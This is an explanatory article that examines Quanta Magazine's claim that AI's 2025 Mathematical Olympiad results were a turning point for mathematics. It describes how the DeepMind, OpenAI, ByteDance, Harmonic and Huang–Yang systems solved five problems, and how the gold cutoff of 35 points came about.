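# The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as the turning point in Quanta's account of AI and mathematics

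## What Quanta says happened in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students write proofs for six hard problems. In July 2025 several artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved five of that year's six. On 13 April 2026 Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and science for general readers, published *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a feature by Konstantin Kakaes that treats those results as the moment when AI began to change mathematical research. It begins, "The tipping point came in the summer of 2025." Kakaes discussed the feature the next month in an episode of The Quanta Podcast (2026) with the same title.

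Kakaes talked mostly to people who already work with AI. The broad judgements come from Terence Tao and Akshay Venkatesh, who have both won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. Ernest Ryu, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Johannes Schmitt, Ravi Vakil, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and Nicolás Libedinsky describe their own experience with the tools. The article also includes Jeremy Avigad, Igor Pak, Joel David Hamkins, Ken Ono, François Charton of the start-up Axiom and Pushmeet Kohli of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Several of these people have ties to the AI industry. Ryu has since joined OpenAI, Ono works at Axiom, and Tao and Gómez-Serrano ran their experiments with two DeepMind mathematicians. The article mentions people who tried the tools and gave up only through Schmitt, who remarks that many researchers stop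 talking to a model that keeps getting things wrong.

### The contest

The first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place in Romania in 1959, with seven countries. More than 110 now take part, according to the organisers' guide, *What is IMO?*. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each solution earns up to seven points, for a maximum total of 42, and full marks require a complete and correct proof. About half the contestants win a medal, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so about one in twelve wins gold. Contestants work alone under the IMO's *Regulations*, and may use pens, rulers and compasses but not books, calculators or computers.

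The rules about problems matter most for judging an AI's score. Participating countries propose the problems, which should be new, and everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the exam is over. A model whose training ended before the exam should therefore not have seen the solutions. But each proposal comes with a solution, so a solver knows in advance that one exists. The solver also knows that it needs only pre-university mathematics and that the organisers think a strong student might find it in an hour or two. A research mathematician usually knows none of this when starting on a problem.

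### Language models and proofs

A large language model starts as a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. Its developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward.

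A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and so uses more computing power on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, then ground, then drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends it. A reasoning model compares a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle with the clues and picks the coffee bean as the best fit. The report names two reasoning systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO: Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI.

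Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and a language model can do the same. These natural-language proofs are slow to check, because a competent reader has to go through them and a fluent argument can hide a false step. The alternative is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean. The author applies small programs called tactics, each of which advances the argument by a logical step, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the finished proof derives the conclusion from the axioms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that works in Lean and was the core of DeepMind's silver-medal-level entry at the 2024 IMO. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues chose Lean because it guarantees correctness, and they call the rigorous checking of natural-language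 reasoning an active research challenge.

### The argument

Kakaes states the case in a few paragraphs at the top of the feature and spends most of the rest on examples. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. In July 2025 several AI systems solved five of the six IMO problems.
2. Few mathematicians had expected the programs to get that good that quickly.
3. The results did not show that AI could do research, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.
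4. They still made people pay attention, and mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them.
5. Those who tried the models found, to their surprise, that they could help with new mathematics.
6. By early 2026 AI was helping to prove results on a par with those in professional journals.

In Kakaes's account, the Olympiad score led mathematicians to try the program, and what they found when they used it was a separate discovery. Kakaes never infers research ability from the score, so the argument can hold even if the Olympiad is a poor test of that ability. The argument would be much weaker if the same mathematicians would have tried the program that autumn anyway.

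The support for these steps is uneven, and research results get most of the space. These range from Ryu's proof, found with ChatGPT's help, that an optimisation method from 1983 converges, to First Proof, a February 2026 test in which AI models solved over half of ten research-level questions. Kakaes adds that no single result was "a world-beating breakthrough". That judgement held for about five weeks, until OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. Quanta's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later said this had shaken the mathematical world.

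The feature says much less about the shock of July 2025. Nobody in it describes having felt that shock, and Kakaes cites no survey or forecast to show what mathematicians had expected. The only person named as turning to the tools after the Olympiad is Ryu, who "started paying more attention to LLMs after the Olympiad results" (LLMs are large language models). Tao and Gómez-Serrano don't fit this sequence well, because they began work with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, in January 2025 and had tried it on 67 problems by late May. Their case shows that AI could be useful in research, but the Olympiad can't have drawn them to it.

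The opening also doesn't name the systems that solved the five problems. It mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only as models that mathematicians chat with in their research. Deep Think appears much later, as one of two tools that Vakil and his colleagues used on a problem in algebraic geometry, and Kakaes does not connect it with the Olympiad. The omission matters to the argument because a mathematician who read about the scores in July and decided to try AI could not necessarily use the systems that had earned them, since OpenAI's model was not available to the public.

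### Two claims under one date

"Tipping point" is the phrase for what happened among mathematicians. Further down, Kakaes writes that the summer of 2025 "marked an inflection point in the capabilities of AI", which is a statement about the machines. The feature moves from one to the other without remark, but they need separate names:

- The **attention claim**: the July 2025 results made mathematicians try AI tools.
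- The **capability claim**: AI's mathematical ability itself changed pace in the summer of 2025.

Either could be true without the other. A famous contest result might draw people to tools that had been improving at the same rate for a year, or the tools might improve suddenly in a summer when nobody was paying attention. Ryu's story shows how easily the two can be confused. He paid more attention after the Olympiad, and that same summer he noticed that the models had become dramatically better at mathematics. Someone in that position can't easily tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from paying closer attention.

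The attention claim would have good support if mathematicians named the Olympiad as their reason for starting to use AI and use rose soon after July 2025. It would be weaker if use was already rising at the same rate in the spring, or if most people gave another reason. A jump in use that autumn might also reflect a better product, since OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, within weeks of the contest.

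The large counts of AI use made so far do not settle this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to search 32,944 mathematics papers, posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, for authors' statements about using AI. The share that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.39% in March (73 of 5,265 papers) to 14.09% in August. But the count begins almost eight months after the Olympiad and has no earlier period for comparison. The level was still low in March, although papers take months to write and some authors will not have disclosed their use. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and October 2026 about how much they used AI and for what, but did not ask what had made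 them start.

The capability claim calls for a different kind of evidence: scores over time on comparable problems. Write *y*(*t*) for the best score any system has reached by time *t*. The claim concerns the slope of *y*, which should be steeper after the summer of 2025 than before it. A gold-medal score concerns the height of *y*. A line that rises steadily will cross every height sooner or later, and the day it crosses a famous one need not be a day on which anything bent. (Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. Kakaes presumably means it loosely, as the point where progress picked up.)

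Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for such bends and published its findings three days after the feature appeared. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, including an index of mathematics benchmarks, and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best across those three, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Epoch AI associates the change with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On its broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

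This counts against the capability claim as Kakaes words it but does not refute it. Most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index score final answers, while the IMO scores proofs, so a sudden gain in writing proofs might barely show up in the index. The most direct test would be to have the same graders score successive models on the same proof problems and see whether the scores jump in mid-2025.

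Kakaes hedges the claim by saying that the change "didn't come out of nowhere." Kohli says that DeepMind has been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, and Charton began in 2019. In those years a handful of people tested the techniques on problems whose solutions they already knew, and by 2024 they were moving on to new ones. This history is equally compatible with a sudden acceleration at the end and with steady progress that most mathematicians noticed late.

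In *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI that Quanta started later in 2026, Kakaes recalls beginning work on the feature in the autumn of 2025 and expecting AI's impact on research to be limited. The Olympiad was already over by then, and it had evidently not persuaded the journalist who would go on to call that summer the tipping point. Kakaes was surprised by what the reporting turned up, but still writes of that time that "Fundamental change had not yet arrived", although the feature's headline said that the revolution had. The newsletter also describes frontier models as having grown exponentially for a decade and a half, and an exponential curve has no inflection point.

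### Quanta's view three months earlier

Quanta had covered the same subject just before the contest, in Jordana Cepelewicz's essay *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, published on 30 April 2025. The Quanta Podcast discussed the essay in its episode *Math and Beauty in the Age of AI*. Tao, Litt and Venkatesh appear in both pieces, so the essay is a useful baseline.

Cepelewicz wrote that mathematicians had not yet built systems that could write a proof from start to finish. She must have meant proofs of theorems that researchers care about, since AlphaProof had fully proved three Olympiad problems the year before. Researchers expected to hand over the tedious parts of their proofs within a few years. By April 2026, Kakaes reported that in some cases AI formulates a conjecture, proves it and verifies the proof with little human help.

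The essay gives the attention claim some of its best support. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that most mathematicians "have their heads buried firmly in the sand", so the Olympiad could still get the attention of many of them. Yet Granville had doubted until recently that AI would soon matter for proving theorems, and he changed his mind before any system scored gold. "The cat's out of the bag," he said. Litt, too, had already concluded from working with AI that much of his own job was "within reach of a machine". What mathematicians could do with AI changed greatly between the two pieces, but they are almost a year apart, and July 2025 is only one of the months in between.

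## How the AI systems solved five problems

The developers of the AI systems announced their Olympiad results one after another in the second half of July 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used a language model that wrote its proofs in prose. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the start-up Harmonic used systems that wrote their proofs in Lean. Two academics, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then got the same result from models that were already commercially available. All of these systems eventually solved Problems 1 to 5, and none solved Problem 6.

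OpenAI has described its method only in interviews and social media posts, while Huang and Yang published every prompt.

### DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024

The 2025 systems are easiest to understand by comparison with Google DeepMind's 2024 system, which fell just short of a gold medal. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, published on 25 July 2024, describes how two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six problems.

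Neither program worked directly from the exam paper. Once the organisers had released the problems, experts translated the five non-geometry ones into Lean by hand. This took skill, and Hubert and colleagues report that the experts spent the whole of the first day unable to translate Problem 5, one of the combinatorics problems. The two mathematicians judging the entry had agreed to translation by hand beforehand, because they cared more about whether the system could solve a problem than whether it could translate one. DeepMind also tried its automatic translator as a side experiment, and it successfully translated three of the five.

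AlphaProof then searched for a proof. It uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. The network reads the current state of a Lean proof (the facts available and the goals still open), proposes several tactics to try next and estimates how many steps remain. The search program is adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. It runs the proposed tactics in Lean, discards those that Lean rejects and puts most of its effort into the branches that look closest to a complete proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove them all, so it favours the part that looks hardest.

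To train the network, DeepMind needed far more formal problems than people had written. It used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, many of them in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Bad translations were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000.

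This was still not enough for the contest problems. For each one, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps. AlphaProof trained on these variations, adjusting its network until it could prove the original. It solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem this way, taking two to three days on each. One of them was Problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved.

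Geometry needed a separate program because Lean's mathematical library lacked many of the basic notions of Olympiad geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a small formal language in which, for example, "cong a b c d" means that the segments *AB* and *CD* have equal length. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies a fixed set of rules until nothing new follows. Hard problems usually require an extra point or line that isn't in the question, and the engine can't add one itself. A language model suggests such constructions, and the engine runs again with each addition.

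Suppose we want to show that the point *X* where two lines *a* and *b* cross lies on a certain circle. The language model may suggest a new point *X′* where line *a* meets the circle. If the engine can show that *X′* also lies on *b*, then *X* and *X′* must be the same point, so *X* is on the circle. This replaces a hard goal with one that the engine can prove with its rules. In 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation.

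By the summer of 2024, DeepMind was already within one point of a gold medal, scoring 28 points with four perfect solutions. Its system solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Experts had to prepare the questions, and the system needed days to answer most of them.

### Gemini Deep Think

A year later, DeepMind dropped the translation. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini earned 35 points by reading the official problem text and writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours a session.

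DeepMind says its model used parallel thinking, which means that it explores several possible solutions at the same time and can combine them before giving a final answer. An ordinary reasoning model follows a single chain of thought. DeepMind also gave this version extra reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It gave the model access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added "general hints and tips" on approaching IMO problems to its instructions.

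Luong and Lockhart's description is too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the system from it. They do not give the number of parallel attempts, the amount of computing, the contents of the collection or the wording of the hints. It is also unclear whether the model learned from the collection during training or could consult it while solving the problems. The IMO's graders marked the solutions, but the organisation confirmed only that the answers were correct and did not examine the system.

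Finishing within the 4.5-hour session shows that the system was fast, a real change from the days that AlphaProof needed. It gives little idea of how much computing power the system used, because unlike a student, who works alone, a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

Google DeepMind had been developing its natural-language approach alongside the formal one, though from outside it seemed to switch from formal proofs to prose in a single year. It had already tried a natural-language system built on Gemini on the 2024 problems and wrote then that the results "showed great promise". Luong led that work as well.

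### OpenAI's experimental model

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before DeepMind. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the OpenAI researchers' social media posts announcing it. According to Alexander Wei, who led the work, the model sat two 4.5-hour sessions, read the official problem statements and wrote prose proofs without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists hired by OpenAI gave its proofs 35 points.

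OpenAI's team has talked mostly about training. Earlier reasoning models learned from questions like those on the AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. An IMO proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to grade, so training on proofs requires another way to assign the reward. Noam Brown, one of the core team's three members, said they had developed new techniques for such hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it scored the proofs during training, which is probably the most important detail it has withheld.

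The other change was that the model used more computing to answer each problem. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, worked for seconds, while the new one worked for hours. In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Sheryl Hsu, the team's third member, recalled that a test on internal problems took a long time to run because the team had increased the computing so much. When Wei graded the output, the improvement made Hsu think that gold might be possible.

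The model also ran in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown called this a "multi-agent" component and declined to explain it in detail. According to the interview, the team waited for the organisers to post the problems, entered them at around one in the morning and let the model run. Wei and Hsu stayed up to read the model's working as it appeared, in which "good" tended to accompany progress and question marks accompanied doubt. On Problem 6, the model repeatedly wrote "seems hard" and, after using a great deal of computing power, ended with "no answer".

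The team was pleased that the model stopped without an answer, which saves users the work of checking a wrong proof. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models would produce a convincing but wrong proof whenever they couldn't solve a problem, and that finding the error took careful reading.

The five successful proofs take effort to read. Some run to five or ten pages, and Wei called their style "a little atrocious", because the team had not trained the model to write readably. The team found that ChatGPT could rewrite the proofs more clearly while keeping them correct, but posted the originals for transparency.

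Wei and Brown both stressed that the methods were general and not built specifically for the Olympiad. Brown had spent years on programs that played only poker or only the board game Diplomacy, and did not want to do that again. Three people did most of the final work in about two months, which is more consistent with general methods than with a large specialised project. But OpenAI has not published the model's size, training data or computing cost, so outsiders can't check the claim that the methods were general. Wei said in the announcement that OpenAI would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and Hsu later confirmed that the new capabilities were not in GPT-5.

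### Why "determine" problems are awkward for a proof checker

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a definite statement, but many Olympiad problems don't give a statement to prove. Of the six problems in 2025, only the geometry problem asked just for a proof. The other five asked contestants to find a value or a set of values and prove their answer was right.

In Problem 1, for example, *n* different lines have to cover a triangular grid made up of all the points (*a*, *b*) where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the *x*-axis, the *y*-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny for each *n* of at least 3.

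When *n* = 3 there are six points, and a little experiment goes a long way:

- The lines *x* = 1, *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 cover the grid, and none of them is sunny.
- The lines *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *y* = *x* cover it with one sunny line.
- The lines *y* = *x*, *x* + 2*y* = 5 and 2*x* + *y* = 5 cover it, and all three are sunny.

No choice of lines gives exactly two. A contestant who sees this will guess, correctly, that the answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n*, and will then try to prove it. A failed proof may suggest a better guess.

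A formal prover can't start until the statement includes a guess at the answer. "Determine the number of sunny lines" is neither true nor false, so it has to become a claim that Lean can check, such as "the number of sunny lines must be 0, 1 or 3." Leaving a blank for the prover to fill doesn't help, since "every number for which such lines exist" would be a correct but useless answer.

In 2024, DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers to each problem of this kind with the help of short computer programs, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. Hubert and colleagues report that this eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. In 2025, ByteDance and Harmonic also had a language model propose the answers. Their proofs are fully formal, but an important part of the mathematics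 was done before Lean was involved.

### Seed-Prover

ByteDance Seed AI4Math's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes the method behind the company's entry. Another ByteDance model first suggested answers for the problems that asked for one, and human experts then translated all six problems. A separate geometry program, built on the same principle as AlphaGeometry, then solved Problem 2 in two seconds.

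Seed-Prover handles everything else. AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, but Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and then repairs it. It begins with lemmas, which are smaller results that may help prove the main one. Lean can check each lemma separately, so later attempts can use any lemmas proved in a failed attempt. In training, the model received a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for anything else.

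ByteDance runs the model at three levels of effort. At the light level, the model writes a proof and revises it up to 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages. It makes 8 to 16 such attempts, and the whole process takes an hour or two. The model solved one problem from the 2022 IMO at this level, writing at most 256 proofs, whereas without revision it needed 8,192 tries. The medium level adds a second loop, which takes any lemma the model has failed to prove and works on it as a separate problem. The model solved Problem 5 at this level.

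At the heavy level, the system first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem without trying to solve it. For a problem about an unknown function, for instance, the conjectures might be that the function always increases, or that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove every conjecture and adds the proven ones to a pool. After some days the pool contains several thousand facts. The system ranks them and passes a few hundred to the model for a final attempt on the problem. The ranking favours facts that took many attempts to prove, because ByteDance found that these were often the crucial ones.

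Problems 1, 3 and 4 all needed the heavy level, and Seed-Prover ran out of time on Problem 1. The IMO had set 18 July as the deadline for AI entries. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced on 23 July that the system had fully solved four problems by the deadline and had earned 2 points for partial work on Problem 1. That made 30 points, a silver-medal score. The system proved Problem 1 later, after further searching. *Seed-Prover*'s abstract gives the total as five out of six, which includes this later proof.

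### Aristotle

Harmonic's system also writes Lean proofs, but it uses more prose along the way. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model first writes an ordinary proof, then breaks it into a chain of short lemmas and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. The model corrects any errors that Lean reports in the translations. A search program similar to AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model gets the list of lemmas back, with each marked as proved or unproved, and writes a new list. It may break the argument into smaller steps or abandon the strategy.

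Aristotle's search uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters, over sixty times as many as AlphaProof's network. Harmonic ran many copies of the loop in parallel, each with its own draft proofs. When a problem remained unsolved, Harmonic retrained the model on records of the failed searches and tried again. DeepMind did something similar in 2024, but AlphaProof trained on invented variations of the problem, while Aristotle trained on its attempts at the problem and its lemmas. As with the other formal systems, a separate program handled geometry.

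Problem 4 shows what the formal step adds. It concerns infinite sequences of positive whole numbers, and one of Aristotle's prose drafts argued that a certain sequence was strictly decreasing and must therefore eventually become constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant, and an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers cannot be strictly decreasing. The draft had used "decreasing" in three different senses. A tired reader might have missed the error, but Lean rejected the inference, and Aristotle filled the gap while keeping the draft's main idea.

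Some of the proofs are also unlike what a person would write. The natural argument for Problem 1 uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but tedious to prove in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic proof about permutations that leave nothing in its original place.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* points out that the proofs did not need human checking, because Lean had verified them. Lean checks the reasoning, but it can't check whether each formal statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper. Harmonic's staff wrote those statements by hand, so anyone who wants to confirm the result has to read them. This takes much less work than reading the proofs, and Harmonic published both. It has not published how long the solutions took.

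### The Huang–Yang pipeline

Only one of the gold-level results came with a recipe that an outsider could follow. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, trained no model of their own. They wrote a scaffold, a program that sends a series of requests to an existing model, and they published the code and the two main prompts. It works like this:

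1. The model receives the problem with instructions to put rigour first. A right answer with a flawed argument counts as a failure, and if the model can't solve the whole problem it should present only what it can prove.
2. The model gets its own solution back and tries to improve it.
3. The same model receives a different prompt, which casts it as an IMO grader. It goes through the solution step by step and lists every fault, without trying to repair any of them.
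4. The model can then review this list and remove complaints that are themselves mistaken. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the solution in the light of the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution if it passes the grader's check five times out of five. It rejects one that still has serious faults after repeated revision.

Step 2 gives Gemini 2.5 Pro more tokens (words or parts of words) for its reasoning. The model can use at most 32,768 on reasoning per request, and even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. Huang and Yang noticed that the first attempt almost always reached this limit, so a second request lets the model use up to 32,768 more.

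The grader's prompt separates two kinds of fault. A critical error breaks the argument, such as inferring *A* − *C* > *B* − *D* from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D*. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would make 2 greater than 4.) A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a proper reason. The grader ignores everything that depends on a critical error, but after a justification gap it assumes the step is true and continues, so that a single report covers the whole proof.

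Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their grader was wrong, but in their experience it seldom missed a critical error, and a few more runs usually caught any it had missed. They had built it from the same model as the solver, so it might have been expected to share the solver's blind spots. More often, it flagged steps that a mathematician would accept. The design tolerates this well because a needless flag only leads to another round of revision, and the five passes at the end make it harder for a bad proof to get through.

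The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 without web search, code or any other tools, whether it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation project MathArena had scored the same models between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of its 32 attempts. Huang and Yang put their own result at about 85.7%, or 36 points out of 42, one more than five perfect solutions earn. No IMO grader marked these proofs, but readers can check all of them in the paper's appendix.

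None of the three models solved Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. OpenAI's model stopped without giving an answer. Gemini produced an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and an incorrect proof that no smaller number would work. The proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the right of the uncovered square in one row and to the left of the uncovered square in another.

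The first version of the paper deserves more caution than the last. It used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Huang and Yang gave the model hints for two of the five problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They argued that such general advice only shortens the search, and both are standard techniques that any trained contestant would consider. But choosing the right technique is part of solving the problem, and whoever chose it for the model may already have known that it worked. In the third version, they removed the hints, changed nothing else and still obtained both solutions, though with more computation. That largely answers the objection. It also shows why it would be useful to know how DeepMind worded its "general hints and tips".

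GPT-5's results are open to a different doubt, because OpenAI released the model after the contest and its training data could have included the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the contest, so their results don't have this problem. MathArena also tested the pipeline independently by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was public. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

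This result matters for Quanta's argument because mathematicians could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025. The publicly sold model could reach a gold-medal score if someone ran it inside the right program and paid for the extra requests. A mathematician who typed a problem into the chat window would have gotten much weaker results from the same model.

### The systems compared

| System | Input | Output | Time | Score |
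|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024 problems) | Experts' translations into formal languages | Formal proofs | 19 seconds for geometry, two to three days for each of the others | 28 of 42 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Official problem text | Prose proofs | Within the 4.5-hour limit | 35 of 42 |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Official problem text | Prose proofs | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 of 42, from graders hired by OpenAI |
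| Seed-Prover | Experts' translations, with answers proposed by a model | Formal proofs | Three days, and longer for Problem 1 | 30 of 42 at the deadline, five problems afterwards |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's translations, with answers proposed by a model | Formal proofs | No figure published | Five problems, with no official mark |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | Problem text, plus hints for two problems in the first version | Prose proofs | No figure published | Five problems, with no official mark |

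Of these, only Deep Think and OpenAI's model are known to have solved five problems in the time that a student gets. The formal systems became faster later. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor that ByteDance released in December 2025. According to AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Launches Seed Prover 1.5 Model for Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, the new model proved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad in Lean within 16.5 hours, enough for 35 points. The problems had been public for five months by then, so this is better evidence of speed than of the ability to solve new problems.

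Access to the systems also widened. Luong and Lockhart said in July 2025 that DeepMind would give a version of its model first to mathematicians and other testers, then to paying subscribers. Pandaily's *ByteDance Releases Math Reasoning Model Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that ByteDance planned to let researchers send problems to the model over the internet. Harmonic had opened registration for early access to Aristotle by September 2025. Aristotle is now publicly available, and mathematicians have used it on new problems. The number theory paper *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026) credits Aristotle with the first proofs of some of its results. One of the human authors then studied those proofs and replaced them with new ones.

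## What "gold-medal level" meant, and who confirmed it

Only students can win medals at the Olympiad, so when a company says its AI system reached "gold-medal level", it means the system scored at least as high as that year's cutoff for a gold medal. In 2025 the cutoff was 35 out of 42 points. DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scores of exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five solutions would have left either system with a silver-medal score.

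### How the cutoff came to be 35

The leaders of the national teams, acting as a jury, set the medal cutoffs after the marking. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Joseph Myers, 2026) quotes the rule they follow. Giving medals to more than half the contestants takes a two-thirds vote, and the usual 1:2:3 ratio of gold, silver and bronze sets a target of one gold for every twelve contestants. Since 2015 the leaders have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce but not the scores involved, which makes it harder for them to favour their own students.

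Contestants with the same total get the same medal. With 630 contestants in 2025, the target was 52 or 53 golds, but 26 contestants had scored 36 or more and another 46 had scored exactly 35, so the jury could award either 26 golds or 72. It chose 72, which is closer to the target, and every formula that Myers tested would have given the same result. If the cutoff had been 36, DeepMind and OpenAI would have announced silver. Gold went to 11.4% of the contestants, the largest share since 1981. The IMO's *Results* give the cutoffs for silver and bronze as 28 and 19.

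The official ranks show that 46 contestants tied on 35 points. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for one national team puts its contestants on 35 in 27th place and its contestant on 34 in 73rd. So 26 people scored more than 35 and 72 scored more than 34, which leaves 72 − 26 = 46 on exactly 35. Evan Chen, who marked scripts at the 2024 and 2025 contests, instead mentions a 45-way tie in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a blog post under the username vEnhance. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus also give 45 in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025).

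Five complete solutions at 7 points each, with nothing for Problem 6, give a score of 35. All three of Britain's gold medallists had these marks, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The contestant who scored 34 lost two points on Problem 3, gained one on Problem 6, and won silver. Few contestants scored on Problem 6. Six solved it, and 55 more earned partial marks.

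The same score can earn different medals in different years. The gold cutoff was a perfect 42 in 1987, 24 in 2021 and 29 in 2024. DeepMind's 2024 entry solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 for 7 points each, and its total of 28 was one short of gold. That score would have comfortably won gold in 2021 but would have been the lowest silver score in 2025. Medals are therefore a poor measure of progress from one year to the next. In *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, carried by *The Standard*, AFP reported that two Chinese companies had announced full marks on the 2026 problems, a score that wins gold whatever the cutoff.

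Some people thought DeepMind had deserved the missing point in 2024. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Ralph Furman argued that any student who could solve those four problems would have earned at least a point on the other two. Myers disagreed, warning that the most obvious ideas on the hardest problems may earn nothing. He had marked the 2024 entry with the mathematician Timothy Gowers, according to Scientific American. Furman's guess is reasonable for Problem 5, which Chen helped to mark. Most scripts on that problem scored 0, 1 or 7, and the single point was for the idea behind the easier case. But AlphaProof could not have earned that point, because it produced either a complete Lean proof or nothing that a marker could reward.

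### Coordination

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. The host country appoints a group of coordinators for each problem. As Chen describes it, they first solve the problem themselves, then write a marking scheme that sets the points for each kind of progress, before seeing any students' work. After the exam, the coordinators and each team's leader separately read that team's scripts, then meet to agree on the marks. The leader translates where necessary and makes the best honest case for the students. The coordinators try to give the same work the same mark, whichever country it comes from.

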